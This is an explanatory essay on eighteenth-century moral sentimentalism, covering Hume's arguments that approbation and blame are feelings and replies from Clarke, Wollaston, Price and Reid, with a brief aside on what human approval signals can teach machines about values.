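# Moral judgement as felt approbation and blame, and learning human values from human approval

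## What are approbation and blame, and who disputed their role in moral judgement?

Approbation and blame are the feelings of moral approval and disapproval that a person has when considering someone's character or conduct. In eighteenth-century Britain, sentimentalist philosophers held that people tell right from wrong by these feelings, while moral rationalists held that they do so by reason, much as they tell true from false in geometry. Philosophers and psychologists still debate the question, which now has a practical side because developers train machines on records of what people approve.

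The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) takes its opening example from a story the primatologist Frans de Waal tells about J., a handyman in a small French seaside town. A neighbour whom J. barely knew kept asking him how to put a skylight in his roof. J. worked at the neighbour's house from morning until late evening, doing more or less the whole job himself. The neighbour's wife cooked lunch and ate it with her husband, but neither of them offered J. anything. The work would normally have cost more than 600 euros, but J. asked for nothing. A few days later, the neighbour mentioned a scuba diving course that cost about 150 euros and said it would be fun to do together. J. said that he would love to go but did not have the money, and the neighbour went alone.

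Most readers of this story feel something against the neighbour and also think that he acted wrongly. The thought is a verdict, which a reader can state, argue for, and withdraw on learning, say, that J. had turned down an offer of payment. Feeling and verdict usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. Someone who has heard the story ten times may still think the neighbour wrong but feel nothing, while someone who merely dislikes his voice feels something against him without having reached a moral verdict. Sentimentalists hold that the two are closely connected and that moral judgement depends mainly on the feeling.

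### The feelings, and where Hume placed them

The best-known sentimentalist is the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776). In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he described approbation as an agreeable feeling and blame as an uneasy one, each "of a particular kind". Hume observed that good wine and good music both give pleasure, yet nobody calls the wine harmonious. The pleasure people take in a generous character differs from both. Not every pleasure or pain that a character causes is moral, either. An enemy's good qualities harm us, but we may still esteem him for them. The feeling is moral only when a person considers the character "in general, without reference to our particular interest". J.'s anger at his neighbour is therefore a mixed case, since he is also short of a day's pay, while a reader in another country has nothing at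 stake.

Hume used the word "spectator" for the person who contemplates and judges, as distinct from the one who acts and those whom the action affects. One person can have more than one of these roles, since people also examine their own characters. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume defined virtue as whatever mental action or quality gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation", and vice as the contrary. The term "moral sentiment" covers both approbation and blame. Blame here is a feeling, so a person can blame a neighbour without saying anything to him. It is directed mainly at character. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, Hume thought that people approve of an action because they approve of the trait they suppose lies behind it.

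These feelings had a place in Hume's general theory of the mind. *Of the Origin of our Ideas* divides everything present to the mind into impressions and ideas. Impressions are the forceful and lively items: sensations, passions and emotions as they first appear. Ideas are the faint images of these used in thinking and reasoning. The red that someone sees in sunshine is an impression, and the red that he pictures in the dark is an idea. Hume held that the two differ only in degree, and that everyone already knows this difference as the one between feeling and thinking. He added that every simple idea copies an earlier impression, so nobody can form an accurate idea of the taste of a pineapple without having tasted one. He allowed that a man who had seen every shade of blue but one could probably imagine the missing shade, but he thought this exception too unusual to overturn the rule.

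This division allowed Hume to state precisely a loose dispute over whether people draw moral distinctions by reason or by feeling. He held that reasoning works on ideas, so if people use reason alone, they approve of one character and condemn another by comparing ideas, whereas if they use feeling, they do so by having impressions. But only liveliness separates impressions from ideas, and Hume conceded that some impressions are faint enough to pass for ideas. He counted moral feelings among the soft and gentle impressions that people commonly mistake for thoughts. This explains why moral judgement can seem unemotional, but it also makes the theory hard to check, because Hume's defenders can tell a critic who finds no feeling in his own calm judgement that he overlooked it.

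### Reason or sentiment

In *Of the General Principles of Morals*, the first section of the *Enquiry*, Hume described the controversy as recent and presented the arguments on both sides. He combined three questions: whether morals come from reason or sentiment, whether people know them by argument or by an immediate feeling, and whether they are the same for every rational being or depend on how humans happen to be made.

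Hume noted, in favour of reason, that people argue about justice with proofs, precedents and analogies, while nobody argues about whether a face is beautiful. A prisoner on trial first disputes the facts and then contends that, even if they are true, his act was lawful. Reason settles the dispute over the facts, so presumably it settles the dispute over the law too. The case for sentiment starts from the claim that virtue is by its nature lovable and vice hateful. No argument can establish in advance what a creature will love or hate, since that depends on the creature. Hume himself held that reason does the preparatory work in moral judgement and that feeling is the last step.

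The rationalist he and other sentimentalists most often had in mind was Samuel Clarke (1675–1729), an English clergyman and a friend and defender of Isaac Newton. Clarke held that people stand in different relations to one another and to God, and that each relation makes some conduct fit and other conduct unfit. For example, it is fit that human beings honour and imitate God because he is infinitely superior to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Clarke*, he thought that anyone with a sound mind can grasp these fitnesses, which are eternal and necessary and don't depend on God's will or on any reward or punishment. Between human beings they require love and equity, and equity means dealing with others as one can reasonably expect them to deal with oneself. J.'s neighbour plainly fails in equity, and on Clarke's view a reader needs only reason to see it.

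Clarke's strongest argument was against Thomas Hobbes, who had traced political and moral obligation to a social contract. Clarke replied that a contract cannot bind anyone unless people already have an obligation to keep contracts. His account of what the relations are was weaker. If God's superiority is one of power, it is not obvious why that calls for worship. If it is moral, the explanation assumes what it should explain.

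William Wollaston (1659–1724) gave a more definite account, in which wrong action is a kind of falsehood. In *The Religion of Nature Delineated* (1722), he defined truth as the conformity of words or signs to the things they express, and said that people can deny a truth by deeds as well as by words. The encyclopedia article *Wollaston, William (1659–1724)* gives the example of property. A man who uses and disposes of a thing signifies that it is his, so if it belongs to someone else, he declares something false. Wollaston therefore held that an act cannot be right if it conflicts with a true proposition or treats anything as other than it is.

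On Wollaston's theory, J.'s neighbour acts as though J. had done nothing for him, or as though he owed J. nothing. But "owed" is already a moral word, which makes the explanation circular. Hume stressed this circularity in a footnote attacking the theory, though he didn't name Wollaston. He also asked why falsehood should be vicious, which Wollaston's test assumes.

The sentimentalists looked to motives. Anthony Ashley Cooper, third Earl of Shaftesbury (1671–1713), pointed out that people have affections such as pity, kindness and gratitude, and that they can also reflect on these affections and like or dislike them. A woman may feel pity, for example, and be pleased that she feels it. For Shaftesbury, moral approval is a second-order liking of this kind, whether for one's own motives or other people's. He thought people naturally approve of motives that tend to the good of all rational creatures.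 Rage or lust may overpower this approval for a time, but only contrary habit and custom can displace it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, on this view, even the kindest dog lacks virtue, because it cannot reflect on its own kindness and act on what it then feels.

Francis Hutcheson (1694–1746) treated this capacity as a sense, like sight and taste. He defined a sense as any disposition of the mind to receive an idea from an object whether one wills it or not. *Sentimentalism* (Kauppinen, 2012) compares approval with taste, since nobody can decide to approve of a motive any more than they can decide that honey will taste bitter. On Hutcheson's account, the moral sense makes spectators feel pleasure or displeasure at actions before any thought of their own advantage. They approve most of benevolence, in the form of a calm desire for the happiness of others.

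He argued for it by ruling out the alternatives, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Rationalist Arguments* lists his observations against self-interest:

- We get pleasure from inanimate objects and do not morally approve of them.
- If two people do us the same service, one from selfishness and one from kindness, we do not approve of them equally.
- We may profit greatly from a traitor without approving of him.
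- We approve of benevolent people in distant history who can do nothing for us.

All this tells against anyone who explains approval by advantage. It leaves Clarke untouched, since Clarke also held that obligation comes before any reward.

Hutcheson needed to show, against Clarke, that reason alone could not explain moral motivation or approval either. He distinguished exciting reasons, which move a person to act, from justifying reasons, by which he meant whatever explains why people approve. Reason, which he defined as "our power of finding out true propositions", can show which means lead to an end, but the end itself comes from the passions. Hutcheson wrote that the truth that a hundred stones are more than one will not move a man to pile them up if he has no desire for heaps. Likewise, the truth that a hundred happy people are more than one will not by itself move someone to work for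 the hundred. An action's fitness for its end cannot explain approval either, because the worst actions can be very well fitted to their ends.

How much this argument proves depends on the definition of reason. Brown remarks in *Moral Sense* that the sentimentalists had a more developed view of what reason does than the rationalists had, and used that view to interpret them. A rationalist who thinks reason can also assess ends will reject the argument at its first step.

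### Four claims under one name

"Sentimentalism" now refers to several claims, each answering a different question about J.'s neighbour. The labels below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Kauppinen.

| Claim | Question | Sentimentalist answer | A rival answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory | Why do people think that he acted wrongly? | Fundamentally, because of what they feel about such conduct | Because they reasoned or intuited that it was wrong |
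| Judgement | What does thinking so consist in? | At least partly in a feeling or similar attitude, or else in a belief about such feelings | In a belief that has nothing to do with feelings |
| Metaphysical | What, if anything, makes the thought true? | His conduct causes or merits such feelings | It is wrong whatever anyone feels, or else nothing is ever wrong |
| Epistemic | What justifies the thought? | A feeling of a suitable kind | Reasoning or intuition |

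A thoroughgoing sentimentalist accepts some version of all four claims, but someone can consistently accept some and reject others. Suppose people condemn the neighbour because they are angry. The explanatory claim is then true in this case, but it could also be true that his conduct would have been wrong had nobody been angry, or that no conduct is ever wrong. Someone can also accept the epistemic claim and reject the metaphysical one, holding that anger is good evidence of a wrongness that exists independently of it, as the pain of a burn is evidence of heat.

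The metaphysical claim can also hold without the judgement claim. People thought about water for thousands of years without thinking of hydrogen, although water contains it. Similarly, wrongness might consist in meriting anger even if people who call an action wrong neither feel anger nor think of it. A philosopher may also hold that thinking the neighbour wrong consists in being against what he did, while denying that such an attitude justifies itself.

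The eighteenth-century writers mainly asked the explanatory question, what in human nature accounts for approval and blame, and did not separate the claims in this way. Commentators still disagree about what Hume took a moral judgement to be.

These questions also matter to people who want machines to learn human values. Nobody has written those values down as a complete set of rules, so developers collect approval signals and train the machine to produce output that earns more of them. An approval signal is any recorded sign that a person approves of the machine's output, such as a rating, a choice between two answers or a click on a thumbs-up button. Whether the machine learns what is good from these signals depends on how approval and value are related. If good conduct is whatever a well-placed spectator approves, then approval recorded under the right conditions is a record of what is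 good. But if feelings only explain why people judge as they do, the record shows how they judge and leaves open whether they are right. A click also falls well short of approbation as Hume described it. He supposed that a spectator has every relevant circumstance in view before feeling approbation or blame, whereas the person who clicks may know little about the matter and is often the one the answer was meant to please.

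## Why did Hume hold that the last step of a moral judgement is a feeling?

Hume argued most fully that the last step of a moral judgement is a feeling in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*. He held that reason finds out what someone did, why he did it and what such conduct tends to bring about, and he spent most of the text arguing that reason could not also take the last step. Thomas Reid (1710–1796), another Scottish philosopher, gave the most thorough reply in *Moral approval implies a real judgment*, a chapter of his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), where he answered Hume's arguments one by one.

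### What reason contributes

Hume thought people praise many qualities largely because they are useful, either to society or to the person who has them. Finding out what is useful takes reasoning. A single act of kindness normally does some good that anyone can see. The usefulness of justice is harder to see because a single just act may do harm, for example when a court makes a poor family return a field to a rich owner. The benefit comes from a general practice of respecting property, and Hume thought lawyers and politicians need very accurate reasoning to settle what that practice should be.

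Hume argued that usefulness is only a tendency towards some end, and that if people were indifferent to the end, they would be indifferent to the means. People prefer useful conduct to harmful conduct, so he concluded that they must have some feeling in favour of the end. He took this to be a feeling for the happiness of mankind and a resentment of its misery. A rationalist could reply that people care about happiness because they judge it to be good. The argument also depends on Hume's theory that moral praise rests largely on usefulness. Hume knew that a critic might reject this theory, so he added five arguments that do not need it.

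### Ingratitude and the rule of right

Hume asked his opponents to take one particular wrong, ingratitude, and say what is wrong with it. One person shows goodwill to another and does him a service, and the other responds with ill will or neglect. J.'s neighbour, who accepted a day's work and gave nothing for it, is a good example. The argument runs as follows:

1. Reason discovers only matters of fact and relations.
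2. The only fact to be found in the ungrateful person's mind is ill will or indifference, and neither is always wrong.
3. The only relation between the two people's conduct is contrariety, since one did good and the other did the opposite. But a man who returns good for ill stands in the same relation to his enemy, and people often praise him.
4. Therefore reason does not discover the wrongness of ingratitude. The circumstances, taken together, arouse a feeling of blame in the spectator.

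The third premise is weak because describing the relation as contrariety leaves out who did what to whom. A rationalist can describe it more exactly as neglecting someone whose help one has knowingly accepted. J.'s neighbour stands in this relation to J., but a forgiving man does not stand in it to his enemy. Hume could still ask why the relation is wrong, but he could no longer say that his opponents had failed to specify a relation.

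Reid objected to the conclusion instead. He agreed that the circumstances arouse blame in a spectator because of the way the spectator's mind is made. But people also see colours and understand geometry because of the way their minds are made, and their judgements in these cases are true or false. Hume had therefore not shown that blame is only a feeling.

Hume also considered the answer that an action is wrong if it breaks the "rule of right". He asked how anyone discovers this rule. If reason finds it by examining the moral relations of actions, and those relations consist in agreeing or disagreeing with the rule, the explanation is circular. This argument works against anyone who explains the rule that way, but Reid did not. In a well-known passage of the *Treatise*, Hume complained that writers on morals pass from what is to what ought to be without explaining how the one follows from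 the other. Reid replied that the first principles of morals do not follow from anything. He thought people see that they are true, as they see that an axiom is true, and work out other moral truths from them. This avoids the circle, but it helps little when two people claim to see opposite principles.

### The sapling that kills its parent

Clarke had compared moral relations with mathematical ones. He thought it as irrational to deny that killing an innocent person is wrong as to deny that three times three is nine, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*. In the *Treatise*, Hume replied that people can demonstrate only four relations: resemblance, contrariety, degrees in quality, and proportions in quantity and number. All four also hold between lifeless things, so if morality consisted in them, lifeless things could be virtuous or vicious.

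Hume gave the example of an oak whose seed grows into a sapling that becomes taller than the oak and destroys it. The parent caused the offspring to exist and the offspring destroyed the parent, just as when a child murders his father. Nobody blames the sapling, so the wrongness of the murder cannot consist in relations that the two cases share. In the *Enquiry*, Hume compared the young tree with Nero, the Roman emperor who had his mother Agrippina killed.

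The obvious reply is that a sapling has no will. Hume answered that the murderer's will is merely the cause of what he does, as the laws of matter are the cause of what the sapling does, and that a different cause does not make a different relation. This is unconvincing, because Nero knew that Agrippina was his mother, and he intended her death. Knowing this about her and intending her death are themselves relations to her, and a tree cannot stand in either. Intending another person's death appears to be the kind of relation Hume had demanded that his opponents find, one that holds only between something in the mind and something outside it.

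Clarke died before Hume published this argument, and John Balguy (1686–1748), another rationalist clergyman, had already published *The Foundation of Moral Goodness* in 1728. But a rationalist of their kind can answer the argument. In Clarke's view, killing someone who has done no harm is wrong because killer and victim are both rational beings and the victim is innocent. A rationalist can therefore hold that the morally relevant relations exist only between beings that can understand them. Reid made a similar point directly against Hume. He said that when a man ought to do something, "ought" expresses a relation between the man and an action in his power, and that no lifeless thing can stand in that relation to anything.

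Hume's example of incest is harder for a rationalist to answer, because animals do have wills. People think incest is criminal in human beings but not in animals. A rationalist might explain that animals lack the reason to see that it is wrong. Hume answered that a wrong must exist before anyone can see it, so on this explanation the animals' conduct is already wrong and they merely fail to notice.

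That defeats the explanation as it stands, but the rationalist can give a better one. Animals may lack an understanding of the ordinary facts, such as what a sister is. A man's knowledge that a woman is his sister can help to make his conduct wrong, but it is not itself a perception of that wrongness. Hume accepted something like this about promises. In a note that Reid quotes, he wrote that a person who says the words of a promise without knowing what they mean is not bound by it.

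The sapling therefore refutes only the view that morality consists in relations that lifeless things can share. Hume noticed that an opponent could raise a similar objection against him, since lifeless things also give people pleasure. In *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, he answered that moral pleasure is of a different kind. He added that virtue and vice make people proud or ashamed of themselves, or make them love or hate others, whereas lifeless objects often have no connection with anyone. This answer is reasonable, but it weakens his case against the rationalists, because they could likewise appeal to a special kind of relation.

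### Looking for the vice in a murder

The sapling example concerns only relations, so Hume used the example of a wilful murder to show that vice is not a matter of fact either. However closely readers examine the murder, they will find passions, motives, intentions and thoughts, but no additional fact that constitutes the vice. "The vice entirely escapes you, as long as you consider the object," Hume wrote. They will find it only when they look into themselves and notice a feeling of disapprobation. Hume compared vice and virtue with colours, sounds, heat and cold, which the philosophers of his time took to be perceptions in the mind and not qualities of objects.

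The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Hume's argument as one of elimination. The understanding only compares ideas and infers matters of fact. It cannot discover virtue and vice, because they are neither relations it could find by comparing ideas nor facts it could infer. Hume held that the murder's wrongness is not the same thing as the murderer's motives and the victim's suffering, though he did not deny that these facts make it wrong.

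A rationalist can accept that point but deny that the understanding does only two things. Richard Price, a Welsh minister and philosopher, did so in his *Review of the Principal Questions of Morals*, first published in 1758. In *How Do We Know What's Right?*, a set of extracts from the *Review*, he called the understanding "a power of immediate perception" that gives rise to new ideas. The encyclopedia article *Price, Richard (1723–1791)* lists duration, space, substance, possibility and cause among the ideas he thought people acquire this way. For example, someone who watches one ball strike another sees two movements but has no sensation of the power that connects them. Price held that right and wrong are simple ideas that also come from the understanding. If so, we should not expect to find the wrongness of a murder among its ingredients, but someone who understands the murder can still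 perceive that it is wrong.

Hume would not have accepted this, because he held that every simple idea copies an earlier impression. His dispute with Price is therefore about where ideas come from in general, and the example of the murder cannot settle it. Price also needs some way to tell a perception of wrongness from a feeling mistaken for one, since people sometimes feel strongly that something is wrong and later change their minds. But Hume could not define his moral feeling either, beyond calling it a particular kind of pleasure or uneasiness.

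Followers of Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) give reason a more definite extra task, which is to test whether everyone could consistently adopt the principle on which a person means to act. If not, they hold that the action is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two counterexamples from recent sentimentalists. Simon Blackburn imagines a man who pays his credit card bill in full every month to avoid interest and late fees. If everyone did the same and card companies made money only from these charges, the companies would close and nobody could pay such bills, yet the man does nothing wrong. Jesse Prinz points out that everyone could kick children in the street without any inconsistency, though doing so is wrong. The examples suggest that a simple test of consistency can't replace moral judgement, but they don't count against Price, who proposed no such test.

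Hume's argument from murder thus refutes the view that wrongness is an observable fact about an action, like the time it took place, but it doesn't establish that wrongness lies in the spectator.

### When there is nothing left to find out

The argument that bears most directly on the last step compares moral judgement with geometry. A geometer knows some relations between the parts of a triangle and infers others from them. Hume thought that a man deciding whether to help his brother or his benefactor is in a different position. He has to know all the relevant facts and relations before he can decide. In the same way, nobody can tell whether a killer is guilty without knowing which of the two men was the aggressor, and a spectator who does not know should put off his verdict. The argument has four steps:

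1. A spectator must know all the relevant facts and relations before he approves or blames.
2. The understanding works by inferring unknown facts and relations from known ones.
3. So once the spectator is ready to approve or blame, the understanding has nothing left to do.
4. Therefore approbation and blame are the work of feeling.

Hume compared two killings to argue that the last step of a moral judgement is a feeling. In Greek legend, Oedipus killed Laius without knowing that Laius was his father. He made a mistake of fact, and people do not blame him as a parricide. Nero knew that Agrippina was his mother when he had her killed. People who detest Nero are not aware of any relation that he overlooked, so Hume concluded that they differ from him in what they feel.

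Reid replied that, by the same reasoning, a judge who has heard all the evidence would have nothing left for his understanding to do, and people ought to call him a feeler instead of a judge. In Reid's view, a person who knows all the facts still has to determine whether he ought to do the action. The answer is usually self-evident to someone with practice in moral judgement, but sometimes he has to reason it out.

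Hume could reply that a judge has a law to apply and can infer his verdict from the law and the facts, whereas the spectator has no such law. But judges do not always reach their verdicts this way. Suppose a statute requires drivers to take reasonable care, and everyone agrees how fast a driver was going, how wet the road was and how far ahead he could see. The judge must still decide whether all this amounts to reasonable care. A reader of J.'s story does something similar when he concludes that the neighbour took advantage of J. He sees what the known facts amount to, though he has not discovered another incident and may feel very little. This looks like neither an inference to a new fact nor a feeling.

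Hume's supporters can say that "took advantage" already expresses disapproval, and that the reader has mistaken a feeling for something he sees. Hume wrote of taste "gilding or staining" natural objects with colours borrowed from feeling. This explanation of the reader's experience is coherent, but nothing in the argument shows that it is correct.

The problem is the first premise. If "all the relevant facts" include the fact that the action is wrong, then the spectator knows that it is wrong before he feels anything. If they do not, he still has to judge whether it is wrong, and Hume has assumed without proof that the understanding cannot do this. Nero's case does not help, because Reid thought that some beings cannot perceive moral truths, just as some cannot perceive mathematical ones. Nero might have known every ordinary fact about the killing and not perceived that it was wrong.

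Part of the argument survives, because two people can agree about everything that happened, and about its effects, and still disagree about whether it was wrong. More evidence of the same sort may not settle the disagreement. A rationalist therefore has to explain what the understanding does at the last step, and saying that it infers is not enough. Price and Reid answered that it perceives or judges directly, but they said little about how.

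### Beauty and ultimate ends

Hume next compared moral judgement to the judgement of beauty. He observed that the Greek geometer Euclid explained all the qualities of the circle without mentioning its beauty, and concluded that the beauty is an effect the figure has on a suitable mind, not something in the circle itself. Likewise, an architect can describe a pillar's base, shaft and cornice, but he cannot point to its beauty as another part. Similarly, the Roman orator Cicero could describe a criminal's rage and insolence and the suffering of his victims, but a listener who felt no indignation or compassion could not find the crime in any of these facts.

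Reid answered that Euclid had not described all the properties of the circle, since mathematicians had found many more. Euclid left out its beauty because his subject was geometry. Reid thought that beauty is a real quality of the circle, which a person with good taste perceives directly. If he is right, the comparison favours the rationalists. Hume's comparison will help readers who already believe that beauty lies in the mind, but it gives others no reason to accept his view of morals.

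Hume's last argument concerns the ends for which people act. If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say that he wants to stay healthy, because sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. Hume held that every series of reasons must stop at something people want for its own sake, and that they want it because of their feelings, not reason. He added that virtue is desirable for its own sake, without any reward. So there must be some feeling by which people distinguish virtue from vice and prefer it.

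Reid agreed that reasons must stop somewhere, and that an ultimate end can't be explained by a further end, because then it would not be ultimate. But he denied that this makes ultimate ends independent of the intellect. A man may act from gratitude with no further aim, but he can't be grateful without believing that someone has done him a favour.

This example is less damaging than Reid supposed, because Hume allowed beliefs about the facts to guide feeling. Reid's objection to the inference is stronger. Proofs in geometry also stop at axioms that nobody proves, but it does not follow that people accept them because of a feeling. Hume was right that people cannot keep giving reasons for their ends forever, but he needed another argument to show that feeling supplies those ends.

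### Is approbation only a feeling?

Hume went beyond arguing against reason and wrote of moral approval, "The very feeling constitutes our praise or admiration." On this view, when a spectator feels this particular pleasure at a character, he already feels that the character is virtuous, rather than inferring its virtue from the pleasure.

Reid thought that approbation contains both a judgement and a feeling, and that the feeling depends on the judgement. In his example, Reid sees a man exert himself nobly in a good cause, admires him and takes pleasure in his conduct. If someone then convinces Reid that the man was bribed, the admiration and the pleasure vanish at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid's Ethics* concludes that he was neither a rationalist nor a sentimentalist in the usual sense.

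The bribery example does not decide between Reid and Hume, because the bribe is an ordinary fact and Hume also held that a spectator's feeling changes when he learns new facts. Jaffro (2006), in *What is Wrong with Reid's Criticism of Hume on Moral Approbation?*, separates the information that goes into a moral judgement from the evaluation. Hume assigned the information to reason and the evaluation to feeling. Reid needed a case in which the facts stay the same and a change in moral judgement alone changes the feeling. Such cases seem to occur, as when someone brought up to think it shameful for a woman to work outside the home rejects that principle and his discomfort fades only later. But a sentimentalist can say that the change of principle was itself a change of feeling, perhaps one that began when the person imagined himself in the woman's position.

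Reid also argued from language. Suppose a friend says that a man acted well and worthily, and then says that the man's conduct gave the friend himself a very agreeable feeling. Reid pointed out that the first statement is about the man and the second is about the friend. We can also deny the first without offence, but denying the second accuses the friend of lying about his own feelings. If approbation were only a feeling, Reid thought, the two statements would mean the same thing.

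Jaffro finds the point about offence doubtful, since telling a film enthusiast that Antonioni's films are dreadful may offend him more than saying that one does not enjoy them. He also argues that people who call an action vicious do mean that the action itself is vicious, and that Hume was claiming they are under an illusion, not trying to explain what they ordinarily mean. A sentimentalist can also say that a moral judgement expresses a feeling without stating that the speaker has it. Reid's argument therefore refutes only the view that moral statements report the speaker's feelings.

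He also objected that if moral judgements are only feelings, a change in human nature could turn vice into virtue. Golub (2019), in *Reid on Moral Sentimentalism*, regards this as a serious problem for anyone who holds that moral facts depend on what people feel, but not for someone who holds only that moral statements express feelings.

Reid's criticisms show that approbation may well include a judgement, and Hume's arguments in the *Enquiry* do not rule this out. But Jaffro points out that Reid left aside Hume's main reason for thinking that the last step must be a feeling. Hume argued in the *Treatise* that moral judgements influence what people do, and that reason alone cannot do this.

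## Can reason alone move people as moral judgement does?

People who think they ought to repay a debt usually feel some inclination to repay it, whereas people who think that Saturn has rings need not feel inclined to do anything. Hume used this difference against the rationalists in the *Treatise*:

1. Moral judgements influence people's passions and actions.
2. Reason alone never influences passions or actions.
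3. Therefore moral judgements do not come from reason alone.

He supported the claim about moral judgements with common experience. People refrain from some actions because they think them unjust, and do others because they think them obligatory. If morality had no such influence, he added, nobody would bother to teach its rules. The influence need not be decisive. J.'s neighbour may have kept the money even though he thought he ought to pay J., and the claim still holds if the thought gave him some inclination to pay.

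### Why Hume thought that reason moves nobody

The claim about reason is more controversial. Hume defended it in *Of the influencing motives of the will* by considering the two kinds of reasoning he recognised. One is demonstration, as in arithmetic. A merchant adds up what he owes because he wants to pay his debts, and without that aim the total would not lead him to do anything. The other is reasoning about causes and effects, which matters to people only if they care about the cause or the effect. Hume concluded that the impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and that reasoning only directs it.

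Hume then argued that reason cannot restrain a passion either. Only an opposite impulse can do that, and if reason could supply one, it could also produce an action when no passion stood in the way. He concluded that reason is, and ought only to be, "the slave of the passions". On his view, what people call a struggle between reason and passion is a struggle between two passions, one of which is calm. Benevolence and the love of life are often so calm that people mistake them for reason. This makes his claim about reason as hard to test as his claim about calm moral feelings.

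Hume's other argument starts from what it is to be contrary to reason, not from observing what moves people. He held that whatever is contrary to reason is false, and that only something that represents the world can be false. An idea can be false because it is a copy and may not match what it copies, but a passion is not a copy of anything. Hume wrote that when he is angry, he no more refers to any other object than when he is thirsty, or sick, or more than five feet tall. A passion therefore cannot be contrary to reason, and Hume accepted that this is true even of preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. People call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads them to choose means that will not work. Hume replied that only the belief is unreasonable in these cases, and that the passion gives way as soon as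 the person corrects the belief.

Hume later extended the argument to actions. He argued that actions cannot be true or false, so they cannot be reasonable or unreasonable. But they can deserve praise or blame, so deserving blame is not the same as being unreasonable. Hume also rejected a reply rationalists might make, that wrong actions at least come from false beliefs. He imagined a man who mistakes a nasty fruit for a delicious one and then chooses the wrong way to reach it. The man makes two errors, but nobody thinks him wicked. Hume admitted that a mistake about right and wrong may be wicked, but argued that right and wrong must already exist before anyone can be mistaken about them.

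Hume's comparison of anger with height is implausible. J. may be angry with his neighbour for taking a day's work and giving nothing in return, but J.'s height is not about anybody. If anger includes a thought about what someone did, part of it can be false. The argument also proves less than Hume wanted, because something that is neither true nor false can still result from reasoning, as a mathematician's delight at a proof does. Hume allowed that very abstract reasoning sometimes gives pleasure. At most, he showed that reason cannot produce or prevent an action by finding it true or false, as it can with a belief.

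### Does the conclusion follow?

Hume argued that moral judgements cannot come from reason alone, because they move people and reasoning alone does not. But even if both premises are true, reasoning might still produce a moral judgement, which then moves the person who makes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that reasoning is a process and a judgement is a state of mind, so Hume also needs to assume that a process which does not motivate cannot produce a state which does. He never defended this assumption, and a similar one about fermentation would be false, since fermentation is not intoxicating but produces alcohol, which is.

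Hume could avoid the gap by taking "reason alone does not move us" to cover every conclusion people reach by reasoning. But then he would have to show in advance that none of these conclusions is a moral judgement that moves people, which is what the rationalists dispute. This is especially hard for him because he held that only experience can show what causes what, so he cannot rule out in advance that some belief causes a desire.

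Hume thought that some beliefs move people. In *Of the influence of belief*, he wrote that the idea of a pleasure or pain influences people when they believe the pleasure or pain is real or coming, though less strongly than the sensation itself. He thought this sensible because people moved only by present sensations would foresee disasters and do nothing to avoid them, while people moved by every passing thought would never have any peace.

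Pogge (2007) gives the usual Humean answer, which is that a belief about coming pleasure moves only someone who desires the pleasure. Someone who wanted to avoid it would be moved in the other direction. This answer is consistent, but Hume described the desire as arising from the expectation, and did not say that a separate desire had to be there first. Another defence is that nobody can believe that something will be pleasant without having felt pleasure before, so the belief does not come from reason alone. That protects Hume's claim about reason, but it also allows that a moral judgement could be a belief formed partly through past feelings. Hume's argument therefore does not prove that moral judgements are not beliefs.

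The philosopher Rachel Cohon proposed a reading in 2008 that removes the gap. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, "reason" names the activity of comparing ideas, and "morals" names the activity of telling good from evil. Telling good from evil moves people and comparing ideas does not, so they are different activities. Read this way, the argument is valid, and it counts against Clarke, who thought that people discover right and wrong by comparing the relations between things. But it does not count against Price, because he held that the understanding perceives right and wrong directly.

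### Someone who judges and does not care

Recent philosophers have mostly discussed a version of the argument that concerns belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) takes this formulation from Russ Shafer-Landau, who rejects both premises:

1. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges an action right has some motivation to do it.
2. Beliefs by themselves neither motivate nor produce anything else that motivates.
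3. Therefore moral judgements are not beliefs.

If this is sound, a moral judgement must be something like a desire, or at least include one.

Philosophers who say that beliefs alone cannot motivate often appeal to a difference in "direction of fit". If there is no milk in the fridge, someone who believes there is some is wrong and ought to change his mind, but someone who wants some there is not wrong and may go out and buy it. It seems that no single state could be both a belief and a desire, since it would have to give way to the facts and also persist against them. Margaret Little replies that a state could do both if it were a belief about one thing and a desire for another. A kind person might, in a single state, believe that someone's pain ought to stop and desire that it stop.

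Motivational internalism is the claim that moral judgement always brings some motivation. Bromwich (2013) traces it to the everyday thought that people's motivation to do an action shows whether they really judge it right. The philosopher Michael Smith adds that motivation changes when judgement does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with Jones, who protests outside an abortion clinic. If someone convinced her that abortion is permissible, anyone who knew her would expect her to stop.

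Motivational internalism is false if there could be an amoralist, a person who judges that an action is right and does not care at all. Most people can imagine such a person, but defenders of internalism usually reply that he does not really make moral judgements. R. M. Hare suggested that the amoralist uses moral words in inverted commas, meaning only that other people call an action right or wrong. An unrepentant criminal might do this when he tells the judge that he knows what he did was "wrong", hoping for a shorter sentence.

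That may be true of the criminal, but not of every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who thinks she ought to work to help the sick and poor, and does so for twenty years. She then decides she has done enough and loses all motivation, though she still thinks she ought to help. She need not be depressed, and after twenty years she presumably knows what "ought" means. Some internalists therefore say only that her judgement must be connected with other moral judgements that did motivate, such as her own earlier ones. But this concession ruins the argument about belief, because if her present judgement can exist without any motivation, it may well be a belief.

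Philosophers dispute whether psychopaths are real amoralists, but the imagined cases are enough to cast doubt on a necessary connection between moral judgement and motivation. Hume claimed no such connection, only that people's duties often govern them. Yet this weaker claim does not establish his conclusion, because people might act on moral beliefs only when they also want to do what is right, just as the merchant acts on his total only because he wants to pay his debts. To refute the rationalists, Hume needed to show that moral judgements move people without a separate desire, and he gave no argument that they do.

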